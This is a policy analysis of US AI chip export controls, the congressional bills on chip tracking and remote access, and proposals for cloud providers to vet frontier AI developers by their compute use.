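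The department presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from U.S. manufacturing and related services. That threshold could be hard to meet with chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. But a package below 51% can still qualify if the Secretary of Commerce finds that it serves the national interest.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers, and the companies can get referrals for federal financing and faster reviews of export licenses, though a license is not guaranteed. On 19 November, BIS began to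 require licenses for chips going to five more countries, which made a faster review more valuable.

Since 30 November, companies have also been able to seek support for single deals without offering all five layers. This should make the program easier to use, but it could mean the government promotes American chips without American models.

Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil doubted in June that the program would change much. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), they urged the administration to use it as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The call for proposals partly meets this objection by favoring markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the department has no fixed scoring formula, and many of the program's buyers would probably have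 chosen American chips without it, since about two-thirds of the world's AI compute already runs on Nvidia's designs.

The Gulf agreements extend the same argument to wealthy countries. In November 2026, the administration agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). BIS had already eased most sales to the UAE in July, despite its earlier fears of diversion there. Supporters of these deals are betting that a close partnership gives Washington more control over the chips than refusing to sell them would.

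### Selling China less than the best

The administration's policy toward China is a compromise. In August 2025, it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips there if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Axios noted that this fits poorly with the argument about research funding, since the government was taking money from the companies it wanted to help. In December 2025, it decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. The Commerce Department has since approved shipments of thousands of H200s to companies including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. The Pentagon alleges that the Chinese military backs all four.

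For this policy to work, Chinese developers must prefer the exported chip to Huawei's chips, and it must still be clearly worse than the chips American developers use. The H200 meets the second condition, since Nvidia's B300 has more than three times its total processing performance. The first condition gets harder to meet as Huawei improves, so the government would have to keep approving better chips. If Huawei caught up with Nvidia, no chip could meet both conditions.

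In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, Brown (2025) quotes Huang as saying that Nvidia cannot "degrade the chips that we sell to China", because Chinese customers would not accept weaker ones. Huang also said that American companies should get "the best and the most and first". These positions are compatible if Nvidia sells China a good chip that is a generation old.

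Officials may also approve sales for reasons that have little to do with Huawei. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. An approval is therefore weak evidence that the official believes the argument about dependence.

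### Screening by the letter of the law

People who want wide sales generally accept customer checks that the law requires. Huang told the House members that national security must set the boundaries and that American companies should compete within them. Two days later, he told the Senate that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully" with whatever policy the government sets, as Global Times (2026) reports. On this view, Nvidia has to find out whether a sale is legal, but it doesn't have to judge whether the sale is wise.

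Senator John Kennedy, a Republican critic of Nvidia, said in December 2025 that he did not consider Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, "an objective, credible source" on sales to China, because Huang stood to gain from them. If Kennedy is right, that is a reason for the government to decide on those sales and for Nvidia to follow its decision.

Nvidia does try to influence the government's decisions. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales to China, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then joined a call with US agencies to explain the Chinese companies' position. The Cyprus Mail reported these details from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's testimony. Companies often comment on rules that affect them, but this means Nvidia and its customers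 helped write part of the law that Nvidia promises to follow.

Nvidia opposes controls built into its chips. In August 2025 it said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit any such feature. It also resisted proposals in Congress for tracking devices in its hardware. But on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* notes that this software can show a chip's approximate location.

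Nvidia may also have told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under future contracts, according to a Financial Times report cited by Yeni Safak. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. A 51% rule would fit the 2023 export control as BIS now interprets it, but it would not be enough under the November rule. A foreign data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies within the reported limit, although the license requirement starts at 758.

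None of these checks concerns the safety of the models a customer builds. Huang told the House members that he wanted both open and closed models to be available, subject to "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", but he did not suggest that chip suppliers should do the evaluating.

### Allies, China or both

Supporters of wide sales agree more about selling to allies than about selling to China. In June 2025, Sacks called China the main adversary of the United States and said that some export controls were necessary, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025). Three months later, after Huawei presented a new AI chip and Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying certain Nvidia processors, he was more worried about the controls. "China is not desperate for our chips," he wrote in a post quoted in a news item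 on the trading platform Webull. He wanted Washington to update its export policy so that Huawei would not gain from restrictions on American companies.

Nvidia's public position has moved away from selling widely. In December 2025, Huang wanted Nvidia to offer China the most competitive chips it could. A year later, the company said that customers in the United States and allied countries should come first, and that it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Nvidia now supports legislation to give the remote access rules a firmer legal basis. Huang told senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, KIOS reports. He said this while Congress was investigating his company,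 so it is hard to tell how much his view has changed.

One can consistently support selling chips to allies but not to China. An ally that can buy American chips has little reason to build a complete replacement. China's government wants a domestic replacement whatever Washington does, so sales there would probably create less lasting dependence. The risk of military use is also greater there. Those who would sell to China as well reply that Huawei funds its foreign expansion with its earnings in China, and that American companies have to compete with it there.

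### What would refute the argument

The argument depends most on the premise that when an American supplier refuses a customer, Huawei makes a sale it would not otherwise have made. If this is false in China, selling American chips there doesn't weaken Huawei or keep customers from buying its chips, and the remaining benefit is revenue that Nvidia could perhaps earn elsewhere.

In China, the premise would fail if Huawei sold every chip it could make whether or not Nvidia was allowed to compete, and if Chinese developers with access to Nvidia's chips moved their software to Huawei's as quickly as those without. American sales would then add to China's total computing power without taking sales or developers from Huawei. Outside China, it would fail if Huawei had no chips to spare for buyers whom American companies turned away.

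Sacks said that China is not desperate for American chips to suggest that controls cannot stop it from building AI systems. But his remark can also support the case against selling widely, because if Beijing can order its companies to stop buying from Nvidia, permission from Washington may not be enough to keep them dependent.

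## The case for refusing Chinese developers and holding suppliers responsible

If selling chips to Chinese developers does not keep them dependent on American suppliers, it mainly gives them more compute. Many members of Congress and some former officials and researchers therefore want suppliers to refuse Chinese developers, whether they buy chips, rent them or get them through a reseller. They also want the law to punish suppliers that fail to find out who their customers are.

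David Feith (2026) made the case at length on 11 June in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Feith was senior director for technology at the National Security Council and now works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He told the senators that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but lacks compute.

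### The shortage of compute

According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. The estimate leaves out China's other chip designers, but their output would have to be very large to change the comparison much.

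Chinese executives describe the same shortage. A vice president in Tencent's cloud business called limited chips and computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI, according to the *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president signed the letter with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and the heads of two other AI policy groups.

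When domestic supply is this small, American sales can make a large difference. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If nearly all of these were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 1.6 times the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

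Feith also answered the argument that refusals strengthen Huawei. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so he thinks it will pursue self-reliance in chips whatever the United States does. He argues that selling more chips would help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud services, which they could export in competition with American ones. His examples show that China doesn't need American controls as a motive, but the controls could still bring Huawei extra customers.

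### Civilian companies and the Chinese military

Supporters of denial think a supplier cannot refuse the Chinese military while serving everyone else, because of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of adapting commercial technology for military use. The ARI letter cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which reviewed thousands of AI-related contracts from the People's Liberation Army. Almost three-quarters of the contractors were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. A cloud provider that checks a Chinese customer's owners and finds only private investors has therefore learned little about whether the customer works for the military.

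The study measured how many of the army's suppliers are civilian, but not how many civilian companies supply the army, and that share could be small. The case for denial doesn't depend on that share being large. A chip seller can't control who uses the models its customer trains, so even a developer with no military contracts today could sign one later.

Supporters also point to particular companies. The ARI letter quotes a senior American official who accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said more generally that advanced chips are "foundational to economic growth and military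 power" in that committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). If he is right, it is hard to separate chip sales that help China's economy from those that help its military.

### Renting instead of buying

Refusing to sell a customer chips achieves little if the customer can rent them. Barron's reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which could not legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The ARI letter describes this arrangement as legal under the rules of the time. At the B200's rating, 15,000 chips total about 45 times the threshold that BIS set in November 2026.

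Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that they rent 670,000 H100 equivalents and calculates that this would add about 60% to China's supply, which implies a supply of roughly 1.1 million without the rentals. Feith used an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. These two supply figures cannot both be right unless they count different things, and the smuggling estimate itself ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Still, the rental and smuggling estimates both suggest that China gets a great deal of its compute by routes other than licensed sales.

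A customer can train a model on rented chips as well as on owned ones, and keeps the finished weights when the rental ends. The provider's power to cut off a customer makes little difference if the provider never uses it.

### Why the duty should carry penalties

Those who want suppliers to refuse Chinese developers don't expect them to turn away profitable customers voluntarily. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder and director of Super Micro, one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of servers to China through Malaysia. Feith said it would be the largest export control case in American history if the allegations are true.

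Feith also described sales that may have been legal. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, apparently leaving a gap that meant Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore could buy servers full of Blackwell chips. He believes they did so for months, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. If he is right, some suppliers sold to Chinese-owned buyers as soon as they thought the rules allowed it, even though President Trump had said Blackwells should not go to China.

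Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked at the hearing on 3 December whether the country could trust such companies "without perpetual oversight". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China. Huang denies that Nvidia knowingly diverted chips.

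A penalty deters a supplier only if the supplier expects to be caught. Smuggling can take years to uncover, so the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 on 22 April 2026 for a bill that would give the government ten years to bring an export case, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

The weak point is enforcement. Feith complained in June that the Commerce Department was on course to add fewer companies to its Entity List in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. Suppliers generally need a license to serve the foreign parties on that public list. The department had also shelved a rule covering listed companies' subsidiaries after Beijing threatened to retaliate. New duties for suppliers would have little effect if the agency enforcing them, BIS, rarely punishes anyone, so Feith asked Congress to supervise it more closely. This record also helps explain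 why supporters want limits set by statute, which a president cannot trade away in negotiations with China as easily as a regulation.

### What the bills would make suppliers do

Members of Congress have proposed four main bills on chips and cloud access. Three address gaps that Feith described: rentals, smuggling, and licensed sales to China. The fourth, the GAIN AI Act, concerned who gets scarce chips first.

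The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers rentals, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans voting against it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network if the Secretary decided that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, but it would not directly forbid any rental. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that BIS could then bring cases against American and foreign companies that broke its restrictions.

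BIS has already restricted many overseas rentals through its November rule, but the bill would give it clearer authority to do so. The House text also applies to chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are, so BIS could require a license for a Chinese company to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia, which the November rule does not restrict.

The House text defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower standard than knowledge, because a company that suspects nothing can still be negligent if a careful company would have asked more questions. The definition doesn't make clear whether the negligence must be the renter's or the cloud provider's. If it is the provider's, a provider could face civil penalties for poor screening alone. The bill does not change the standard for criminal liability.

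Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a narrower version for the Senate. It covers customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only when they rent basic cloud infrastructure such as servers and storage. IAPS points out that a Chinese developer could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the cloud provider also runs the software, and recommends covering such platforms too. The House version seems too broad, since it may cover all kinds of online software, including access to American AI models. The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and the Senate had let an earlier version lapse in 2024.

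The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would make chip designers responsible for keeping track of their products after they are resold. Chip companies would have to provide a way to verify where their advanced chips are and report signs that chips have been diverted to restricted buyers. The Commerce Department would study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement by its sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga.

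The AI Overwatch Act concerns direct sales. Mast introduced it in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42–2 on 21 January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). As introduced, it required the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving certain licenses. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Congress could block a license with a joint resolution. This power is limited because a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution. Democrats on the committee supported the bill after an amendment added a two-year ban on sales to China and other adversaries.

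Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, and Warren sponsor the Senate version, which shortened the ban to 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that each export would not reduce American supply, take up foundry capacity needed elsewhere or help unauthorized users gain remote access, according to Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The department could not issue blanket approvals. A supplier would probably have to provide much of the evidence for each certification, including who would use the chips.

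Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate's version of the 2025 defense bill, which passed 77–20 in October, included the act, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Banks says the Commerce Department adopted the act's main principles in the H200 rule of January 2026.

The other bills have a better chance. On 3 December 2026, Scott agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act into the final version of this year's defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He also approved the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Remote Access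 Security Act is not among these bills, but the AI Overwatch Act now contains its own provisions on remote access, with McCormick's support.

The final text was not yet public on 5 December, and accounts of it differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version from November that permanently bans both sales and remote access. Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, and President Trump has to sign it. Trump has often said that China should not get Blackwells, but as of 11 November the administration had not endorsed the chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had, however, added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act.

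### Who lobbied for and against them

The groups behind the ARI letter lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act. FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also lobbied for it in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action urged House members to vote for the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act as well.

Nvidia led the campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with help from the White House. Banks told Huang on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the bill, and that Huang had called it "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he did not recall the remark and did not know the bill's details. David Sacks and Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist close to Trump, opposed the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China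 advances out of committee* (2026).

The technology industry has been divided. By July 2026, all three bills now in the defense package faced significant industry opposition, but the companies involved varied from bill to bill, according to a press report that Banks reposted as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that other companies signed a letter supporting the Chip Security Act and rejected the claim that it would hurt American sales abroad.

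Cloud providers have different interests from Nvidia's. The GAIN AI Act would have given American cloud providers priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips, so they stood to gain from a bill that limited Nvidia's choice of customers. The Remote Access Security Act would regulate the cloud providers' own sales, and CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt compliance systems built on the assumption that rentals are not exports. It would affect Nvidia indirectly, if providers with Chinese customers bought fewer chips.

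### The burden on lawful trade

Opponents argue that broad duties will drive honest customers to other suppliers. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, warned in September 2025 that burdensome limits on chip exports and cloud access could slow the adoption of American AI worldwide. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, compares the chip bills to the satellite controls Congress imposed in 1998, after which foreign customers turned to other suppliers. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he says he wants the defense bill to pass without the chip bills.

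The comparison is partly right, because an ally may avoid American products if it fears that Washington will later restrict their use. But satellite buyers in 1998 could buy from experienced European manufacturers. A data center in Norway that stopped buying from Nvidia and AMD in 2026 would have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere, especially if Huawei can make only 1% or 2% as much computing power as the United States. This argument gets weaker over time, since a foreign competitor could use the demand from such buyers to expand.

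Supporters also claim that some of the duties would make trade easier. If a seller can show where its chips are, the government has less reason to fear that a shipment to Malaysia or Indonesia will end up in China. BIS now requires licenses for both countries, so reliable tracking might help an honest buyer get one. Feith adds that the AI Overwatch Act would speed up exports to trusted allies.

Neither reply addresses what screening would cost companies that have no Chinese customers. A small cloud provider would still have to ask its customers who owns them and whom they serve, and it has fewer lawyers than Amazon or Microsoft to do the work. The cost would depend heavily on how broadly Congress writes the law. IAPS supports the Remote Access Security Act but would limit it to items on the government's control list and to cloud services on which a customer can train or run AI models, because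 a broader text could give officials sweeping power over ordinary software.

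## The case for vetting every frontier developer, whatever its country

Under the export rules, a data center operator in Virginia can rent 100,000 chips to an American company without asking what the company plans to build. Some AI policy researchers consider this a serious gap. They worry about models that could help people make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks automatically or cause harm in ways their developers did not expect. A model can pose these risks wherever its developer is based, so these researchers want suppliers to check every customer, including American ones, that buys enough compute to train a frontier model.

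Some industry executives have supported the idea. Microsoft's Brad Smith called in 2023 for customer checks modeled on those in banking. Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, wanted the United States to sell its best chips only to buyers that agreed to minimum standards for AI. Most of the detailed proposals concern cloud providers, which keep more control over their customers than chip sellers do.

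### What a cloud provider would have to do

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks on any customer whose total computing, measured in operations, passes a threshold. Renting 1,000 chips for ten months would count the same as renting 10,000 for one month, whereas the 12 million TPP limit in the November 2026 export rule counts only the chips in use at one time. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that level.

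Suppose a California company rents chips from Amazon. Amazon already counts the hours for billing and can convert them into operations. It would receive warnings when the company reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before the company reached 100%, Amazon would confirm its legal identity, its directors, the purpose of the computing, and the people who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. If the company had not completed these checks in time, Amazon would end its access.

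Amazon would keep a record of which customers it accepted and refused, but it would report to the government only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. The government could then order Amazon to pause or stop the service. Most of the warning signs that Egan and Heim list concern nationality, such as a board with ties to a country of concern. Two others, unclear funding and a request for much more compute than the leading models use, could apply equally to an American company.

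Egan and Heim also opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese companies. They argued that a cloud provider can see how much computing power a Chinese customer uses and cut off access at any time, and that a ban would push the customer toward suppliers the US government cannot observe. They wanted to require a license only for companies on the Entity List.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers. It took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which relied on American developers to report their own large training runs and asked cloud providers to report only foreign customers. The paper proposed that providers keep records on both groups, so that someone could check the developers' reports. If a developer claimed to have trained several small models, for example,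 the provider would check whether the developer's chip use fit that account.

The provider would tell the regulator when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could also refuse compute above the threshold until the developer proved it had notified the government, and slow or limit a suspicious customer's work in the meantime. The developer would have a right to appeal.

Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. The chip's 16-bit rating implies a lower number, about 38,000. Renting 38,000 chips for 90 days at the 2024 price of a little over $2 an hour each would cost roughly $170 million. The export rule starts to apply at 758 H100s, which would need more than 12 years to do the same work.

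*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) surveys a wider range of controls. Its 19 authors, several of whom were then at OpenAI, disagreed about which controls would be desirable. They propose no threshold, but they want to exempt everything below industrial scale and have regulators review any threshold at least once a year. In their version, cloud providers identify their large customers and report each one's compute use to a regulator, whether or not anything looks suspicious.

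Sastry and colleagues also suggest that a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit the results of an audit of its model before it could get the chips. If the provider later found a violation, it could restrict access immediately. The audit comes closest to vetting for safety because it examines the model itself, while identity checks and compute totals show only who the developer is and how large its project is.

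### How far the comparison with banks holds

American banks have to find out who owns a corporate customer, look more closely at risky customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Cloud providers are in a similar position, since they see a customer's orders before any official does. Vetting should cost them much less than it costs banks, because very few companies train frontier models. Financial companies in the United States, which serve millions of customers, spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

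Banking history also shows that such duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Some customers then began splitting large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime in itself.

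The comparison with banks fails in other ways. Money laundering is a crime with a legal definition, so a bank knows roughly what to look for, but "dangerous AI development" has no such definition. A bank can see where a payment comes from and where it goes, while a cloud provider can count chip-hours but normally cannot see a customer's code or data. A bank can also freeze the money left in an account. A cloud provider can stop a training run in progress, but once the run is over, the customer has the weights and can take them elsewhere.

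An international system also supports banks. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes common standards and names countries that do not meet them, and 166 national intelligence units share information. Compute has no similar system. Heim and colleagues warn that if the United States acted alone, the riskiest projects might move to countries with less scrutiny.

### Attempts to make it law

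On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large AI training runs. The Secretary of Commerce could grant exemptions, or impose special conditions on customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, presented the proposal mainly as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services.

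Egan and Heim had wanted thorough checks on a few very large customers, including American ones. The department instead proposed checks on every foreign customer, however small, and none on Americans. The difference arose partly because the government was relying on an emergency powers law that covers dealings with foreigners. Heim and colleagues thought regular checks on domestic customers would probably need new legislation.

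The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) traced it mainly to Biden's executive order on AI and to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in 2021. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks could still have gone ahead under Order 13984. BIS returned to the subject in its November 2026 rule, which requires suppliers to ask about Chinese ownership but not about safety.

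California came closer to checking everyone. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm. Most of its duties fell on developers, but it also regulated anyone who operated a large computing cluster. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required these operators to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train such a model. They would also have needed to be able to shut down the chips a customer was using to train one, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

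The bill made no distinction between American and foreign customers, but its definition of a cluster left a gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a cluster meant machines on a fast network that can together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At the speeds that export law uses, this would take about 50,000 H100s calculating with 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would have been too small to count, although a customer could have used it to perform 10^26 operations in about three months.

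A year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53. It requires developers who use more than 10^26 operations to be open about their safety practices and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million, as Rahman explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations. Both laws place these duties on the developer, not on the company that rents it the chips.

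Researchers have continued to propose a role for suppliers. Under a plan in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a cloud provider would calculate each customer's total with a simple formula:

operations = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer that ran 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days would use about 10^25 operations. The provider would check its totals against its bills and send the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. The government would then have a good record of who had trained large models, but the reports would often arrive too late to stop a training run, since a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports.

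Proposals to slow or halt frontier development would give suppliers more power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud providers to deny compute above a threshold to anyone without official approval. Governments could then pause frontier training by withholding approvals, and providers would enforce the pause. Rahman describes a proposed international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 operations and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. With thresholds that low, suppliers would be checking far more customers than a few frontier developers.

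### Privacy and trade secrets

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that customer checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Supporters reply that providers would mostly use billing data they already have, without looking at customers' code or training data. Heim and colleagues add that European data protection law protects individuals much more strictly than companies, and that only large companies use the amounts of compute in question.

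This reply answers the fear of mass surveillance as long as the threshold stays high. It would not have worked for the Commerce Department's proposal, which covered foreign customers of every size. Privacy is still a concern for the people who own and run the companies, since the records that Egan and Heim suggest include their home addresses and dates of birth. American officials who collected this information about Europeans could face a legal challenge. The European Union's highest court has already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

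Frontier developers often keep secret how much compute they used for a model, because the figure helps rivals estimate the cost of matching the model. Sastry and colleagues warn that if a regulator collected such figures, it would attract spies from companies and governments.

Sharing records between providers could also cause problems, because some providers compete with their customers. If Amazon and Google, which both rent chips to Anthropic, pooled their records, Google would learn a rival's total compute. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This would hide customers that use only one of the two providers, but Google would still learn that Anthropic also uses Amazon.

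The privacy objection is much stronger against checks on people who only run models than against checks on those who train them. Training customers are large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that finished models are used through huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. A provider that tried to vet all these requests would have to monitor ordinary users.

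### Private companies as judges

A cloud provider earns money from the customers it would be checking. Sastry and colleagues think this gives it "flawed incentives", because it would tend to let too many customers through. It could also wrongly refuse a competitor, or drop a small customer whose checks cost more than its business was worth.

Sastry and colleagues propose that the law decide who gets compute and that providers carry out the decision. Website hosts already work this way when they shut down an illegal drug market. The proposal also includes safeguards such as public consultation on new rules, whistleblower protection and court review.

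This moves the decision from companies to officials, who could also misuse that power. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a government that controls compute might suppress dissent or favor politically influential companies. Officials would also need a way to judge whether a model will be safe before it is trained. Compute is a convenient proxy because it is easy to measure, but a model trained with a lot of it can be harmless.

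In early 2024, Heim and colleagues found no explicit law requiring a cloud provider to stop a customer from training a model that someone might later misuse. Until such a law exists, a provider that wants to vet for safety has to rely on its own terms of service. Heim and colleagues encourage providers to add safety conditions to these terms. The objection applies fully to this approach, because the provider would write the rules, judge the customer and decide on the penalty.

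### Splitting the work and owning the chips

A developer could try to avoid the checks by renting from several providers and staying below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard to do for a frontier model. Each new generation has needed about ten times as much compute as the one before, so if the threshold is just above today's largest models, the developer of the next one would need more than ten providers with enough chips to spare. Few providers are that large. The argument depends on where the threshold is, because a developer whose model needed only slightly more compute than the threshold could split the work between two providers.

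Rahman concludes that developers could escape thresholds by dividing their training among many small sites, and recommends that governments register clusters of chips as well as training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) names methods that do not depend on the size of a site, such as whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip. Providers could also compare their customer lists, but competitors that exchange such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this, as it did in 2014 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

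Developers that own their data centers are a bigger problem for the scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists them as a limit on what cloud records can cover. Three of the five leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and SpaceXAI, rely on their parent companies' chips. By Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025, those three had about 52% of the compute used by the five, so a check by an independent cloud provider would miss more than half of the compute it was meant to cover.

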